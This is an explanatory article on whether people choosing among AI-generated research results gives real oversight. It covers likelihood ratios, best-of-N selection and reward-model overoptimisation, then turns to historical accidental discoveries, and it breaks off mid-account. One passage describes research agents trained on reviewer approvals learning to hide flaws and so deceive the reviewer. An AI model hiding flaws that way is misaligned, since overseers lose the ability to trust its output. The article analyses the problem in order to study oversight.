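# Human Selection of AI Research Results as a Form of Oversight

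## What does selecting among AI research outputs involve?

In automated research, AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act over many steps) propose ideas, run experiments or construct proofs, and write up the results with little human direction. People still take part, often through selection, which means choosing which outputs to keep, pursue or publish. Suppose a group of agents produces a thousand candidate results, and a researcher reads summaries of twenty and endorses two, vouching that they are sound so that others can rely on them. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether the researcher judged the work or gave it a rubber stamp, an approval that flawed work would have received just as readily.

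Some systems already work at something like this scale. From 12 February 2026, the Fully Automated Research System (FARS) ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers, roughly one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a dashboard for people deciding which of these papers to read. It maps the papers by topic, novelty and the score an automated reviewer gave each one. Of the first 103 papers, 75.7% scored between 5 and 6, a band labelled "acceptable", and very few scored higher. Scores this close together give readers little help in choosing between papers. The dashboard shows people where to look, but Pal and Mueller are clear that it does not validate any scientific claims.

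### The pipeline and its points of human entry

Systems differ in detail, but most of them go through some version of these five steps.

| Step | What the agents do | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Search the literature, propose hypotheses, drop those too close to published work | Set the topic, pick or veto hypotheses |
| Experiment | Write and debug code, run it, keep the best runs | Approve the design and the comparisons before anything runs |
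| Analysis | Compute the statistics, then go on, retry or change direction | Look at the raw data, decide what the result means |
| Write-up | Draft text, figures and citations | Check the claims against the data |
| Automated review | Score the draft as a referee would | Read what survives, then accept, reject or send back |

How many of these openings a person uses is a design choice. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a 23-stage pipeline with seven settings for human involvement. At one extreme, the system runs from idea to paper alone, and at the other, it waits for approval at every stage. One setting in between stops at three gates: literature screening, experiment design and final quality review. Another asks for the researcher's input at six decisions that shape much of the later work, such as forming the hypothesis. On ten machine learning topics, this kind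 of targeted help led to better papers than either extreme. This suggests that where a person steps in matters more than how often, though the papers were scored on overall quality, on a ten-point scale, rather than on whether their findings were true.

The same system adjusts its pauses to the researcher's record. It stops more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and does not pause at stages where the researcher almost always approves. This is sensible if the researcher read the work carefully before approving it. But if the researcher was rubber-stamping out of fatigue, the system removes the checkpoint even though the researcher never checked the work.

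Much of the selection also happens before a person sees any results. In Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a language model picks the most promising run at the end of each experimental stage, and the next stage builds on it (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) that a finished manuscript may rest on a result picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a run. A reader who sees only the selected run cannot tell whether its result reflects a real effect or a lucky attempt.

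### Four human acts

"Human judgment" in this literature covers at least four acts: setting the question, filtering results, recognising what a result means, and endorsing it. A person can do any of them without the others.

Setting the question means deciding what is worth finding out. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that people should keep making this decision even if AI outperforms them at the core tasks of science, because a choice among thousands of drug candidates, for example, depends partly on what people care about. They compare it to an election, where a machine that could forecast the winner with certainty would still not replace the vote.

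Filtering reduces the outputs to a number someone can handle, usually by quick criteria. To get one of their papers for a machine learning workshop, Yamada and colleagues kept one of 136 generated ideas, one of 16 experiment attempts and one of 6 drafts. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea called for, and whether the formatting was clean. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting a draft, but a paper can meet all of these criteria and still be wrong.

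Recognition is harder to define. It means seeing that a result is real and what it is about. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives a good example. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the company's Co-Scientist agent a problem about how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Within two days the agent returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched what Penadés's team had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published. Penadés could immediately see the value of that answer, whereas someone without his years of work on the problem would have had only the ranking to help them choose among five plausible explanations.

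Recognition can also fail when the experiment runs as planned. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the work and concluded that none of the compounds was new, as da Silva, Du and Eyal recount in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026). The laboratory had made materials, but its team had misidentified them.

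Endorsement takes the least effort, since a name or a click is enough. Heidari and Mohseni would ask for a named person who can state reasons and has real authority to say no. Their motive is partly practical, because nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or went along with the one an AI ranked first, but colleagues can ask the researcher to defend it.

In the example of the thousand results, the machines made the largest cut, from a thousand to twenty. The researcher then filtered the twenty down to two and endorsed those two. Whether any recognition took place depends on what the summaries contained and what the researcher already knew.

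### What oversight is for

Oversight here means that people check research to catch mistakes before others build on them, can stop or redirect the work, and are accountable for the outcome. Endorsing a result might not, on its own, accomplish any of this.

A researcher's ability to find errors can be measured by comparing how often they approve sound work with how often they approve flawed work. The ratio of those two rates is the likelihood ratio of an endorsement, and when it is 1, the approval carries no information. The rejection rate alone does not measure this ability, since someone who picks two of twenty summaries at random also rejects eighteen. Good results may also be scarce. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a count of about 5,000 machine-generated ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations. At that rate, a thousand ideas would include about four, and nothing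 guarantees that any of them would be among the twenty that reach a human reader. If the agents write the summaries, the summaries will also leave out any errors the agents did not notice.

Approval at the end of the pipeline also comes late for changing the direction of the research. By then the experiments are over, and the reviewer can discard the work or send it through the pipeline again.

King (2026), who worked on Adam, an early robot scientist that studied yeast genes, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that putting a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an "illusion of accountability". A real overseer needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. The researcher with twenty summaries has the authority and perhaps the competence, but not much information. King also argues that responsibility should depend on who has control and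 knows the risks, rather than falling automatically on whoever gives final approval.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it, also makes all this worse. Da Silva and colleagues see a similar overtrust in laboratories. They connect it with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that industrial automation leaves people to watch for rare and serious failures, but takes away the daily practice that would help them deal with one.

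### The scientist as selector and evaluator

Several writers expect selection to become the scientist's main job, and some of them welcome it. They expect this largely because automation makes research papers easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to decide whether a question matters or an answer is reliable. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes this point and warns that automated selection may favour problems that are inexpensive, easy to measure and likely to give positive results.

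*The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (Tan, 2025) treats science as a problem of allocating limited time, attention and money, and argues that it needs people in two roles. The selector decides which ideas, hypotheses and experiments get resources, and keeps deciding as the work unfolds. The evaluator gathers the information for those decisions by checking hypotheses for novelty and feasibility, looking for flaws in experimental designs and catching errors in code. Together, these roles involve much more than reading summaries, so citing Tan in favour of a light human role omits half the work the paper describes.

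Such descriptions have become common in 2026. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers, describes the researcher's role as shifting from execution to direction-setting, periodic review and evaluation. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist interviewed by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments their agents ran overnight. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places much current work at or below a level of autonomy where AI executes the research and people keep the authority to verify and accept it.

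Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, agree about this shift but are warier about what counts as evidence of judgement. AI can generate critiques and rationales as easily as papers, so a well-written justification for a choice no longer proves that anyone thought about it. They want records, made at the time, of which alternatives researchers rejected and when they overruled the AI.

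### Whether choosing is enough

Three positions recur in this debate, and the most favourable to selection is that choosing is the essential scientific act. Tan argues that discoveries have worth only because people value them, so whoever decides what matters and stands behind that decision contributes what makes the work science.

This does not guarantee that people choose well. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He drew on decades of expertise to pick two candidates, and Co-Scientist picked three. Google DeepMind, which makes Co-Scientist, reports that in tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs showed a benefit and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to establish which of them chooses better, but King draws a related lesson from chess, where a human partner's contribution was valuable while the programs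 were imperfect and could become neutral or harmful as they improved. Tan could answer that Peltz's picks were predictions about biology, while the decision to work on liver fibrosis was a choice about what matters, which tests on cells could not settle.

The opposing position is that choosing means little for someone who has not done the work. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares the change to craftsmen becoming machine operators. In the craft model, a single researcher is responsible for the question, the method and the judgment. In the pipeline model, agents perform the steps while a supervisor watches, possibly without understanding the results. King warns that a researcher who has never analysed raw data may be unable to recognise a misleading automated analysis. Heidari and Mohseni allow a good deal of delegation but also hold that someone who cannot program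 cannot faithfully check a simulation. They cite an experiment in which AI help with learning a new programming library impaired people's later understanding and debugging.

Tan partly agrees, saying that automating the lifting at a gym defeats the purpose of going and that students still need to practise production. But Tan counts careful selection and evaluation as lifting too, and compares AI to a forklift that brings more weights to lift. The disagreement is about whether evaluating research is enough to build and keep the skill needed to evaluate it. The programming experiment is evidence about learners, so it doesn't show what happens to a scientist with twenty years at the bench who stops running experiments.

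The remaining position is that the importance of human selection depends on whether anyone can test the result. Ding and colleagues consider discovery trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model's own judgment, determines what counts. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, its correctness hardly depends on how closely a person read the abstract. Google DeepMind contrasts mathematics and computer science, where a computer can do much of the checking, with laboratory fields, where cells take time to grow and validation remains slow and costly.

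*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, while a fuzzy task has no such test and experts may disagree about what success is. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper calls a fuzzy task hard to supervise when people make systematic errors in judging it.

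Even when a result has a clear test, the test does not do all the human work. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a mathematician can follow a proof line by line and learn that a theorem holds without learning why. Formal verification shows that a formal statement follows from its premises, but someone still has to recognize whether the statement captures the original question and what the theorem is good for. A proof checker can therefore take over much of the purpose of endorsement, but not this recognition.

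Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, contains many fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests and judge what the scores imply. AI agents already do some of this work, including automated alignment researchers, which propose and test alignment methods. In the early stages that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the targets and judge how far the results carry over to other settings. Later, agents would also devise the research directions and metrics, and human researchers would evaluate the outputs roughly as a funding body evaluates the outputs of a grant.

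The forum post *Automated alignment research abductively* sketches a procedure for selecting among papers written by AI. Voters would pick winners, an annotator would review them, and a committee would approve the revised versions. The author's research agent wrote four papers in about thirty minutes. The author admits that these papers are flawed, thinks some human intervention is probably still necessary, and leaves open whether the voters and the committee would be people or machines.

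## When does a person's choice carry information about quality?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all knowledge grows through what he called blind variation and selective retention. People, animals and whole sciences produce variations without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do. On this view, a researcher who picks two good results out of twenty is doing an essential part of science, and it hardly matters that machines produced the twenty.

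The word "blind" has caused much of the argument about the theory. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defines blindness as not knowing in advance how useful an idea will be, and points out that Campbell never required the variations to be random. Someone who applies the quadratic formula already knows that the answer will be right, so there is nothing to select. Thomas Edison knew what he wanted from a lamp filament but still had to test the candidates, which often failed on durability or some other requirement. Selection therefore matters most when the person or system generating ideas knows least about how good they are. If an agent writes a hundred hypotheses without knowing which are true, its readers have to do the selecting.

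The French mathematician Henri Poincaré put choice at the centre of invention half a century before Campbell. He wrote that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but most combinations are worthless, so inventing means choosing. He added that the word "choice" wrongly suggests a shopper looking over a display of samples. In his view, useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind, because a feeling for mathematical beauty, which he found almost impossible to write down as rules, keeps them out. A researcher choosing among twenty machine-written summaries is much closer to the shopper than to Poincaré's inventor.

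Campbell also thought that evolution produces shortcuts, which he called vicarious selectors. Vision, for example, saves an animal from having to find its way by bumping into things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he considered these shortcuts more efficient than the trial and error they replace, but not necessarily more accurate. A reviewer's quick impression of an abstract is a similar shortcut, because it substitutes for repeating the experiment.

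Critics dispute how much of science the theory explains. Christophe Heintz objects to Campbell's assumption that science evolves by blind variation and selective retention. Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory* (1995) defends most of the theory but points out that some kinds of selection are much weaker than others. Someone trying ten keys in a lock, for example, can't open it if none of them fits. Selection achieves far more when people vary the best results of one round to make the next. Someone who approves or discards finished papers is doing the weaker kind, because they can only choose among the papers they are given. Campbell's theory supports that role only if the person can tell which papers are good.

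### How many bits a choice can hold

Picking one of N outputs supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one output from a thousand supplies at most about ten bits. The researcher who endorsed two of twenty summaries chose one of 190 possible pairs, which supplies at most 7.6 bits. The agents that cut a thousand results down to those twenty supplied up to 138 bits, so by this count they did most of the selecting.

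These are upper limits, and a random choice can reach them. A number between one and a thousand drawn from a hat also takes ten bits to write down, but it contains no information about which output is good. To find out whether a person's choice contains such information, we need to know how it changes with the quality of the work.

### The likelihood ratio of an endorsement

An endorsement's likelihood ratio compares a person's approval rates for sound and flawed work, and its effect follows from counting. The number of outputs that are sound and approved is the number of sound outputs times the approval rate for sound work. The number that are flawed and approved is the number of flawed outputs times the approval rate for flawed work. Dividing one count by the other gives

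**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that an output is sound before anyone has judged it, and the posterior odds are the odds once the reviewer has endorsed it.

Suppose that 10% of outputs are sound, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The table compares three reviewers of the same work.

| Reviewer | Approves sound work | Approves flawed work | Likelihood ratio | Rejects overall | Endorsed work that is sound |
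|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 4 | 74% | 31% |
| Lenient | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 29% | 11% |
| Random | 10% | 10% | 1 | 90% | 10% |

Out of a thousand outputs, the careful reviewer endorses 80 of the 100 sound ones and 180 of the 900 flawed ones. This triples the share of sound work, from 10% to about 31%, but most of the endorsed outputs are still flawed. The lenient reviewer endorses the same 80 sound outputs along with 630 flawed ones. Rejecting 290 outputs might look diligent to a colleague, but it raises the share of sound work only from 10% to about 11%.

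The random reviewer rejects more than anyone else, but their choices carry no information about quality. A reviewer may have a low acceptance rate only because they are strict or short of time or space.

The rarer sound work is, the better a reviewer must be at telling it from flawed work. If one in ten results is sound, a reviewer must approve sound work at 9 times the rate of flawed work for half of the approved work to be sound. For 90% of it to be sound, the ratio must be 81, so a reviewer who approves 80% of sound work can approve just under 1% of flawed work. If good outputs are as rare as the 21 genuine innovations among about 5,000 machine-generated ideas, a ratio of 4 raises their share from 0.4% of all outputs to about 1.7% of approved ones. Raising it to half would take a ratio of about 237.

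The same calculation can be done in bits. When 10% of outputs are sound, a perfect reviewer supplies an average of 0.47 bits of information about soundness per output. The careful reviewer supplies about 0.10 and the lenient one about 0.003. Both make a thousand decisions, so the number of decisions doesn't measure how much information a reviewer supplies.

The percentages in the table are invented. Measuring a real reviewer's ratio requires testing them on work whose soundness is already known, because a log of approvals and rejections doesn't show which approvals were correct. The ratio also depends on the kind of flaw. The same person might catch most coding errors and almost no statistical ones. If two careful reviewers made independent errors, their combined ratio would be 16, and 64% of the work they both endorsed would be sound. The second approval adds little if both reviewers overlook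 the same flaws.

The information a reviewer has can matter as much as the reviewer's skill. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tests this by comparing an exact automated verifier with versions that each have one defect, in a setting where a program can compute the true score of every text. A verifier that used only outcomes picked the worse of two texts 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. A verifier that read the text with a noise level of 5% picked the worse one only 4.3% of the time. A person who sees only the final scores of an experiment has a similar problem if the flaw is in how the agents ran it.

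### Picking the best of many

Often the task is to find the best output in a batch, and a weak judge can do this surprisingly well. Suppose a batch has N outputs, whose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reviewer forms an impression of each output, on the same scale, and picks the one with the highest impression. Let ρ be the correlation between impression and quality. If the reviewer's errors are also normal, an output with an impression of s has an expected quality of ρ × s. The expected quality of the pick is therefore ρ times the expected highest impression.

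| Outputs judged | Expected highest impression | Expected quality of the pick if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

A correlation of 0.3 between a reviewer's ratings and quality is poor, since the reviewer's errors vary more than three times as widely as the quality of the work. Even so, the output rated highest out of a thousand is, on average, nearly one standard deviation above the mean quality, a level that exceeds 83% of the outputs. Probably the best quantitative argument for selection is that even a vague sense of quality is worth using when outputs are easy to produce.

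But having more outputs to choose from is a poor substitute for good judgment. Going from ten outputs to a thousand takes a hundred times as much reading but only about doubles the expected gain. Raising the weak judge's correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 also doubles the gain, without any additional outputs. A perfect judge choosing among four outputs would do slightly better than the weak judge choosing among a thousand. To match a perfect judge with ten outputs, the weak judge would need roughly four million. If the correlation is zero, the expected gain is zero for any number of outputs.

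The weak judge will also overestimate the output they pick. The pick from a thousand looks 3.24 standard deviations better than average but is really 0.97 better, because the judge has selected for errors in an output's favor as well as for quality. The table also assumes that the judge forms an impression of every output. A weak judge who reads only twenty, chosen at random from the thousand, can expect a gain of 0.56 standard deviations.

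### When searching harder stops helping

In the normal case, searching through more outputs always helps a little. This depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. An output with an extremely high score is either excellent or badly misjudged, and the more outputs someone searches, the more the result depends on which is more likely.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for cases where quality has an upper limit and the score is quality plus an independent error. With normal errors, each further increase in the size of a mistake makes it rarer by a growing factor, so very high scores remain good evidence of quality and the pick keeps getting better. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, the factor is constant, and the expected quality of the pick levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare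 but much more common than under a normal curve, the factor falls towards one, so a huge mistake is hardly any rarer than a large one. Beyond some point, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the expected quality of the pick falls back to that of a random output.

The choice can be even worse than a random one if the judge's errors vary most on bad work, and Gui and colleagues show that this can happen with normally distributed errors too. This seems a realistic worry for research. A sound experiment can only find an effect about as large as the real one, but a bug or a leak of test data into training can produce a far larger one. Someone who picks the most impressive of a thousand results might therefore pick the most flawed experiment.

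A judge's average accuracy gives little warning of bad picks. When someone picks the best of 64 outputs by score, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time, so a judge who is reliable on the other 99% can still choose badly. In one simulation, scores ranked outputs fairly well overall even though searching further eventually made the picks worse.

But failures of this kind were uncommon in tests with real AI models. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with reward models, networks trained to predict how good a response is. When one reward model was given the answers without the questions, its picks were most often correct when it chose among four answers. With 256 to choose from, the share of correct picks was about six percentage points lower. When it was also given the questions,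 there was no statistically supported decline. A different way of hiding the question also produced no clear decline, so missing context alone can't explain the failure. In a wider set of tests on public data, all the failures were in code generation.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also shows that selection can keep improving even when scores have heavy tails, provided that correct answers dominate among the extreme scores. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to the top of the scale, where it compares how often sound work gets such a high score with how often flawed work does.

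### When the outputs adapt to the judge

So far the outputs have not depended on the judge, but they do when developers train agents on a reviewer's approvals, or when agents revise their drafts until an automated reviewer approves them. This optimisation pressure removes the errors that the reviewer catches and leaves the ones the reviewer misses. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

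Suppose the careful reviewer from the table can usually see the flaws in 750 of the 900 flawed outputs, and approves only 60 of those. The reviewer can't see the flaws in the other 150, so approves them as often as sound work, which adds 120. This gives the same total of 180 flawed outputs endorsed as before. Now suppose developers train the agents on these approvals until the visible flaws disappear.

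If the agents have learned to fix the flaws, 850 of the thousand outputs are now sound, and so is 85% of what the reviewer endorses. If they have learned to hide the flaws, only 100 outputs are sound, and so is only 10% of what the reviewer endorses. In both cases the reviewer approves 80% of all outputs and finds none of the flaws that used to be visible, and the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1 because the reviewer can't see any of the remaining flaws. The approval record is the same whether training has taught the agents to fix their flaws or to deceive the reviewer, and only a different kind of check could distinguish the two.

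Poincaré noticed something similar in his own work, which involved no machines or training. His sudden inspirations sometimes failed when he tried to verify them. He observed that these false ideas would almost always have been elegant if true, so judging them by elegance did not filter them out.

AI researchers have studied the problem mostly with reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's responses to score well on the imitations. The gold-standard score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. This happened both with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, and with picking the best of n responses. Picking the best of n produced both the rise and the fall at a smaller distance from the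 original model's usual responses.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the gain can't exceed σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and K measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from what the system would normally produce. For picking the best of a thousand outputs, K is about 5.9, so the ceiling is 3.44 standard deviations. A perfect judge gets 3.24, which is quite close to that ceiling.

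The number of human comparisons also puts a ceiling on the gain. This ceiling has the same form, with roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons in place of K, and the lower ceiling applies. Once K exceeds that logarithm, more searching can't raise the limit and may start to exploit the judge's mistakes. More comparisons do raise the limit, but only slowly, since the gain grows with the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the source of the preferences, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They liken the process to choosing among normally distributed outputs using noisy preferences, which is close to the position of the weak judge above.

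*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result. It considers an AI agent that pursues a fixed objective, which scores outcomes and contains only limited information about what the designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is useless but harmless, while a highly capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information. An agent with the right intermediate capability would be both safe and useful.

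The proof is about agents that act on the world, so it doesn't directly apply to a person choosing papers, who can also change the criteria after a bad experience. But human approvals are one way of sending such bits, and a yes or no on a finished paper sends at most one. If developers use those approvals as the target for very capable research agents, the agents will have a lot of freedom in everything the approvals don't specify.

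### What the likelihood ratio leaves out

The likelihood ratio counts all sound results equally, so a cautious reviewer can get an excellent ratio by endorsing only results that are obviously true, such as a small variation on a well-known experiment. This is a problem under Simonton's definition of creativity, which multiplies together how original an idea is, how useful it is and how little its creator knew in advance about its usefulness. An idea that scores zero on any of the three has no creativity. A reviewer who endorses a few surprising results and is sometimes wrong may contribute more to science than one who is always right about trivial ones. How much more depends on how bad a false alarm would be, and therefore on what people want to do with the result.

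The ratio also doesn't measure responsibility. A head of laboratory who signs every paper without reading it has a ratio of 1, but because of the signature, other people still know whom to question and, if necessary, blame. That accountability might lead the laboratory to do better work before papers reach the head. This would raise the base rate of sound papers, but the signature would still be no evidence that a particular paper was sound.

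Finally, the ratio covers only the outputs that reach the reviewer. Suppose that 100 of a thousand results are sound and the agents choose twenty at random to summarise. On average, two of the twenty are sound. A reviewer who makes no mistakes endorses those two and rejects the rest, but the other 98 sound results go unread. If the agents instead chose the twenty with a filter that had a likelihood ratio of 4, about six would be sound, and the same reviewer would still miss the other 94.

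## What did recognition take in accidental discoveries?

The likelihood ratio is a single number that measures how well a reviewer can tell sound work from flawed, but it doesn't show what that ability consists of. Accidental discoveries are useful for studying the ability, because the scientists who made them were looking for something else and nobody had told them the result was there. In the four cases below, the scientists left their own accounts of what they saw and how they came to believe it.

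### A glowing screen in Würzburg

In late 1895 the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, now known to be streams of electrons, which an electrical discharge produces in a nearly airless glass tube. He had covered the tube with black paper. During a discharge, he noticed that a screen coated with a fluorescent salt was glowing some distance away. The paper should have blocked any light from the tube, and a few centimetres of air are enough to absorb cathode rays.

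Röntgen spent the next seven weeks on the glow and rarely left his laboratory, according to Thomas Kuhn's *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In *On a New Kind of Rays*, Röntgen reports that the screen lit up two metres from the tube and behind a book of a thousand pages, but that 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped the rays almost completely. He repeated many of the observations with photographic plates, so that they no longer depended on his eyesight in a dark room.

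He also tested the obvious explanations, that the new rays were cathode rays or ultraviolet light. Magnets bend cathode rays, but even strong magnets had no visible effect on the new rays. When he used a magnet to move the spot where the cathode rays hit the glass, the new rays came from the new spot, so the cathode rays were evidently producing them. Prisms of water and carbon bisulphide bent ordinary light but not the new rays, which counted against ultraviolet light.

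By the end of December Röntgen had shown that the rays existed and were unlike any known kind, but he didn't know what they were. He suggested longitudinal waves in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light, and admitted that the idea needed a firmer foundation. The idea was wrong, and the question stayed open until 1912, when Max von Laue and two colleagues showed that crystals diffract X-rays much as a fine grating diffracts light.

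### A discarded culture plate

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, went on holiday and left some plates of staphylococci, a common kind of bacteria, on his bench. A mould got into one of the plates, and the colonies around the mould turned translucent and seemed to be dissolving. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming explains that bacteriologists of his generation saw one microbe hold back another almost every week. He thought this familiarity had delayed the study of antibiotics, but he found the dissolving colonies extraordinary.

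Fleming told his audience, "My only merit is that I did not neglect the observation," but he did neglect it at first. In *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?*, Sand (2019) quotes the biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, who writes that Fleming examined the plate, saw nothing interesting and put it in a tray for disinfection. The disinfectant happened not to reach the plate. Fleming noticed the effect later, when he picked out the plate to show Pryce, a former colleague who had dropped in.

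From then on Fleming worked quickly and well. He grew the mould on its own, streaked different microbes across the plate towards it, and found that some stopped growing several centimetres short of it. Other moulds he tried had no such effect. He also reused a technique from his earlier work on lysozyme, an antibacterial substance in tears. Lysozyme had acted most strongly on bacteria that don't infect people, whereas penicillin acted most strongly on some bacteria that cause common infections. Even at a dilution of 1 in 1,000, penicillin stopped staphylococci from growing in human blood without harming the white blood cells. Every antiseptic he had previously tested had destroyed white cells at some concentration.

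Penicillin broke down easily, and Fleming's attempts to concentrate it failed because, as he put it, "We were bacteriologists - not chemists". A few trials on patients went fairly well, but he rarely had a supply when a suitable patient turned up. In 1929 he published the suggestion that penicillin might treat infections, but he went on using it mainly to isolate bacteria in the laboratory.

Accounts differ on how well Fleming understood penicillin's importance. He told his Nobel audience that he had been convinced doctors would use it once somebody could concentrate and stabilise it. According to the Science History Institute's *Alexander Fleming*, he did not realise how important the discovery was, and for a decade thought of penicillin as a laboratory aid and an antiseptic for wounds and surface infections. He kept the mould alive and, as *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports, sent it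 to anyone who asked, hoping somebody else could isolate the drug. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used penicillin to cure eye infections in newborn babies, but Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, finds little further work on treatment until 1940.

Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, took up the problem in 1938. They came across Fleming's finding while searching the medical literature for antibacterial substances, as *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin* recounts. Florey was interested because the mould acted on staphylococci, which resisted the new sulphonamide drugs. Chain, a biochemist who had already purified lysozyme, was intrigued that nobody had managed to identify the active ingredient. They obtained Fleming's strain, concentrated the penicillin and in 1940 reported dramatic improvements in infected mice. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*,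 Florey (1945) attributed the progress in antibacterial research to using suitable methods and co-ordinating them.

### An antenna that was too warm

In 1963 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began adapting a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey for radio astronomy. Wilson hoped to measure faint radio waves from a halo around our galaxy. The halo should have been too weak to detect at a wavelength of 7.35 centimetres, so they planned to start there and check that their equipment picked up nothing.

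Radio astronomers express the strength of noise as a temperature. Wilson (1978), in *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, calculates that the antenna should have registered 3.3 kelvin, with 2.3 from the atmosphere and 1 from the antenna's walls and the ground. It registered about 7.5 kelvin. Engineers had found similar excesses in earlier Bell systems, but these were smaller than the measurement errors. Penzias and Wilson used a switch to compare the antenna directly with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. That source could not be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and the antenna was at least 2 kelvin warmer, so they had to take the excess seriously.

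Penzias and Wilson pointed the antenna at New York City to check whether the excess noise was man-made. They swept it from overhead towards the horizon to measure the atmosphere's contribution, and calculated the galaxy's, which was about 0.02 kelvin when the antenna pointed away from the Milky Way. They removed a pair of pigeons roosting in the horn and cleaned up the droppings. Later they taped over the riveted joints and took apart the narrow section where the horn met the receiver. The excess barely changed. After almost a year, the Earth had moved far enough around the Sun to rule out a source in the solar system, and any radiation left by a high-altitude nuclear explosion in 1962 should have weakened considerably.

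The explanation came by chance, when Penzias mentioned the noise to Bernard Burke of MIT during a conversation about other matters. Burke remembered hearing about theoretical work by James Peebles, in Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, on radiation left over from a hot early universe. Penzias called Dicke, whose team came to inspect the equipment and soon accepted the measurement. The two groups published side by side in 1965. Penzias and Wilson kept the cosmology out of their own letter because they had not worked on it and thought their measurement might hold up even if the theory failed. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted in 1949 that the leftover radiation would have a temperature of 5 kelvin, but Penzias and Wilson learned of this only after the discovery.

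### Scruff on the charts

Jocelyn Bell, now Bell Burnell, was a PhD student at Cambridge who helped build a radio telescope for finding quasars, compact and very distant sources that twinkle at radio wavelengths. From July 1967 the telescope produced 96 feet of chart paper a day, or 384 feet for each scan of the sky, and she read all of it by eye. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?*, Bell Burnell (1979) explains that the team decided against using a computer at first because they didn't yet know how the telescope behaved and because a person can recognise kinds of signal that are hard to describe in a program.

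After a few hundred feet of chart, she could tell twinkling sources from interference. Six or eight weeks into the survey, she noticed some "scruff" that didn't look quite like either, and realised she had seen it before in the same patch of sky. It also appeared at night, when twinkling should have been weakest. She began making faster recordings to see the signal in detail, but for weeks recorded only receiver noise. One day she skipped the recording to go to a lecture, and the ordinary chart showed the scruff had returned while she was away. She finally caught it on 28 November, according to the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*. It was a string of pulses one and a third seconds apart.

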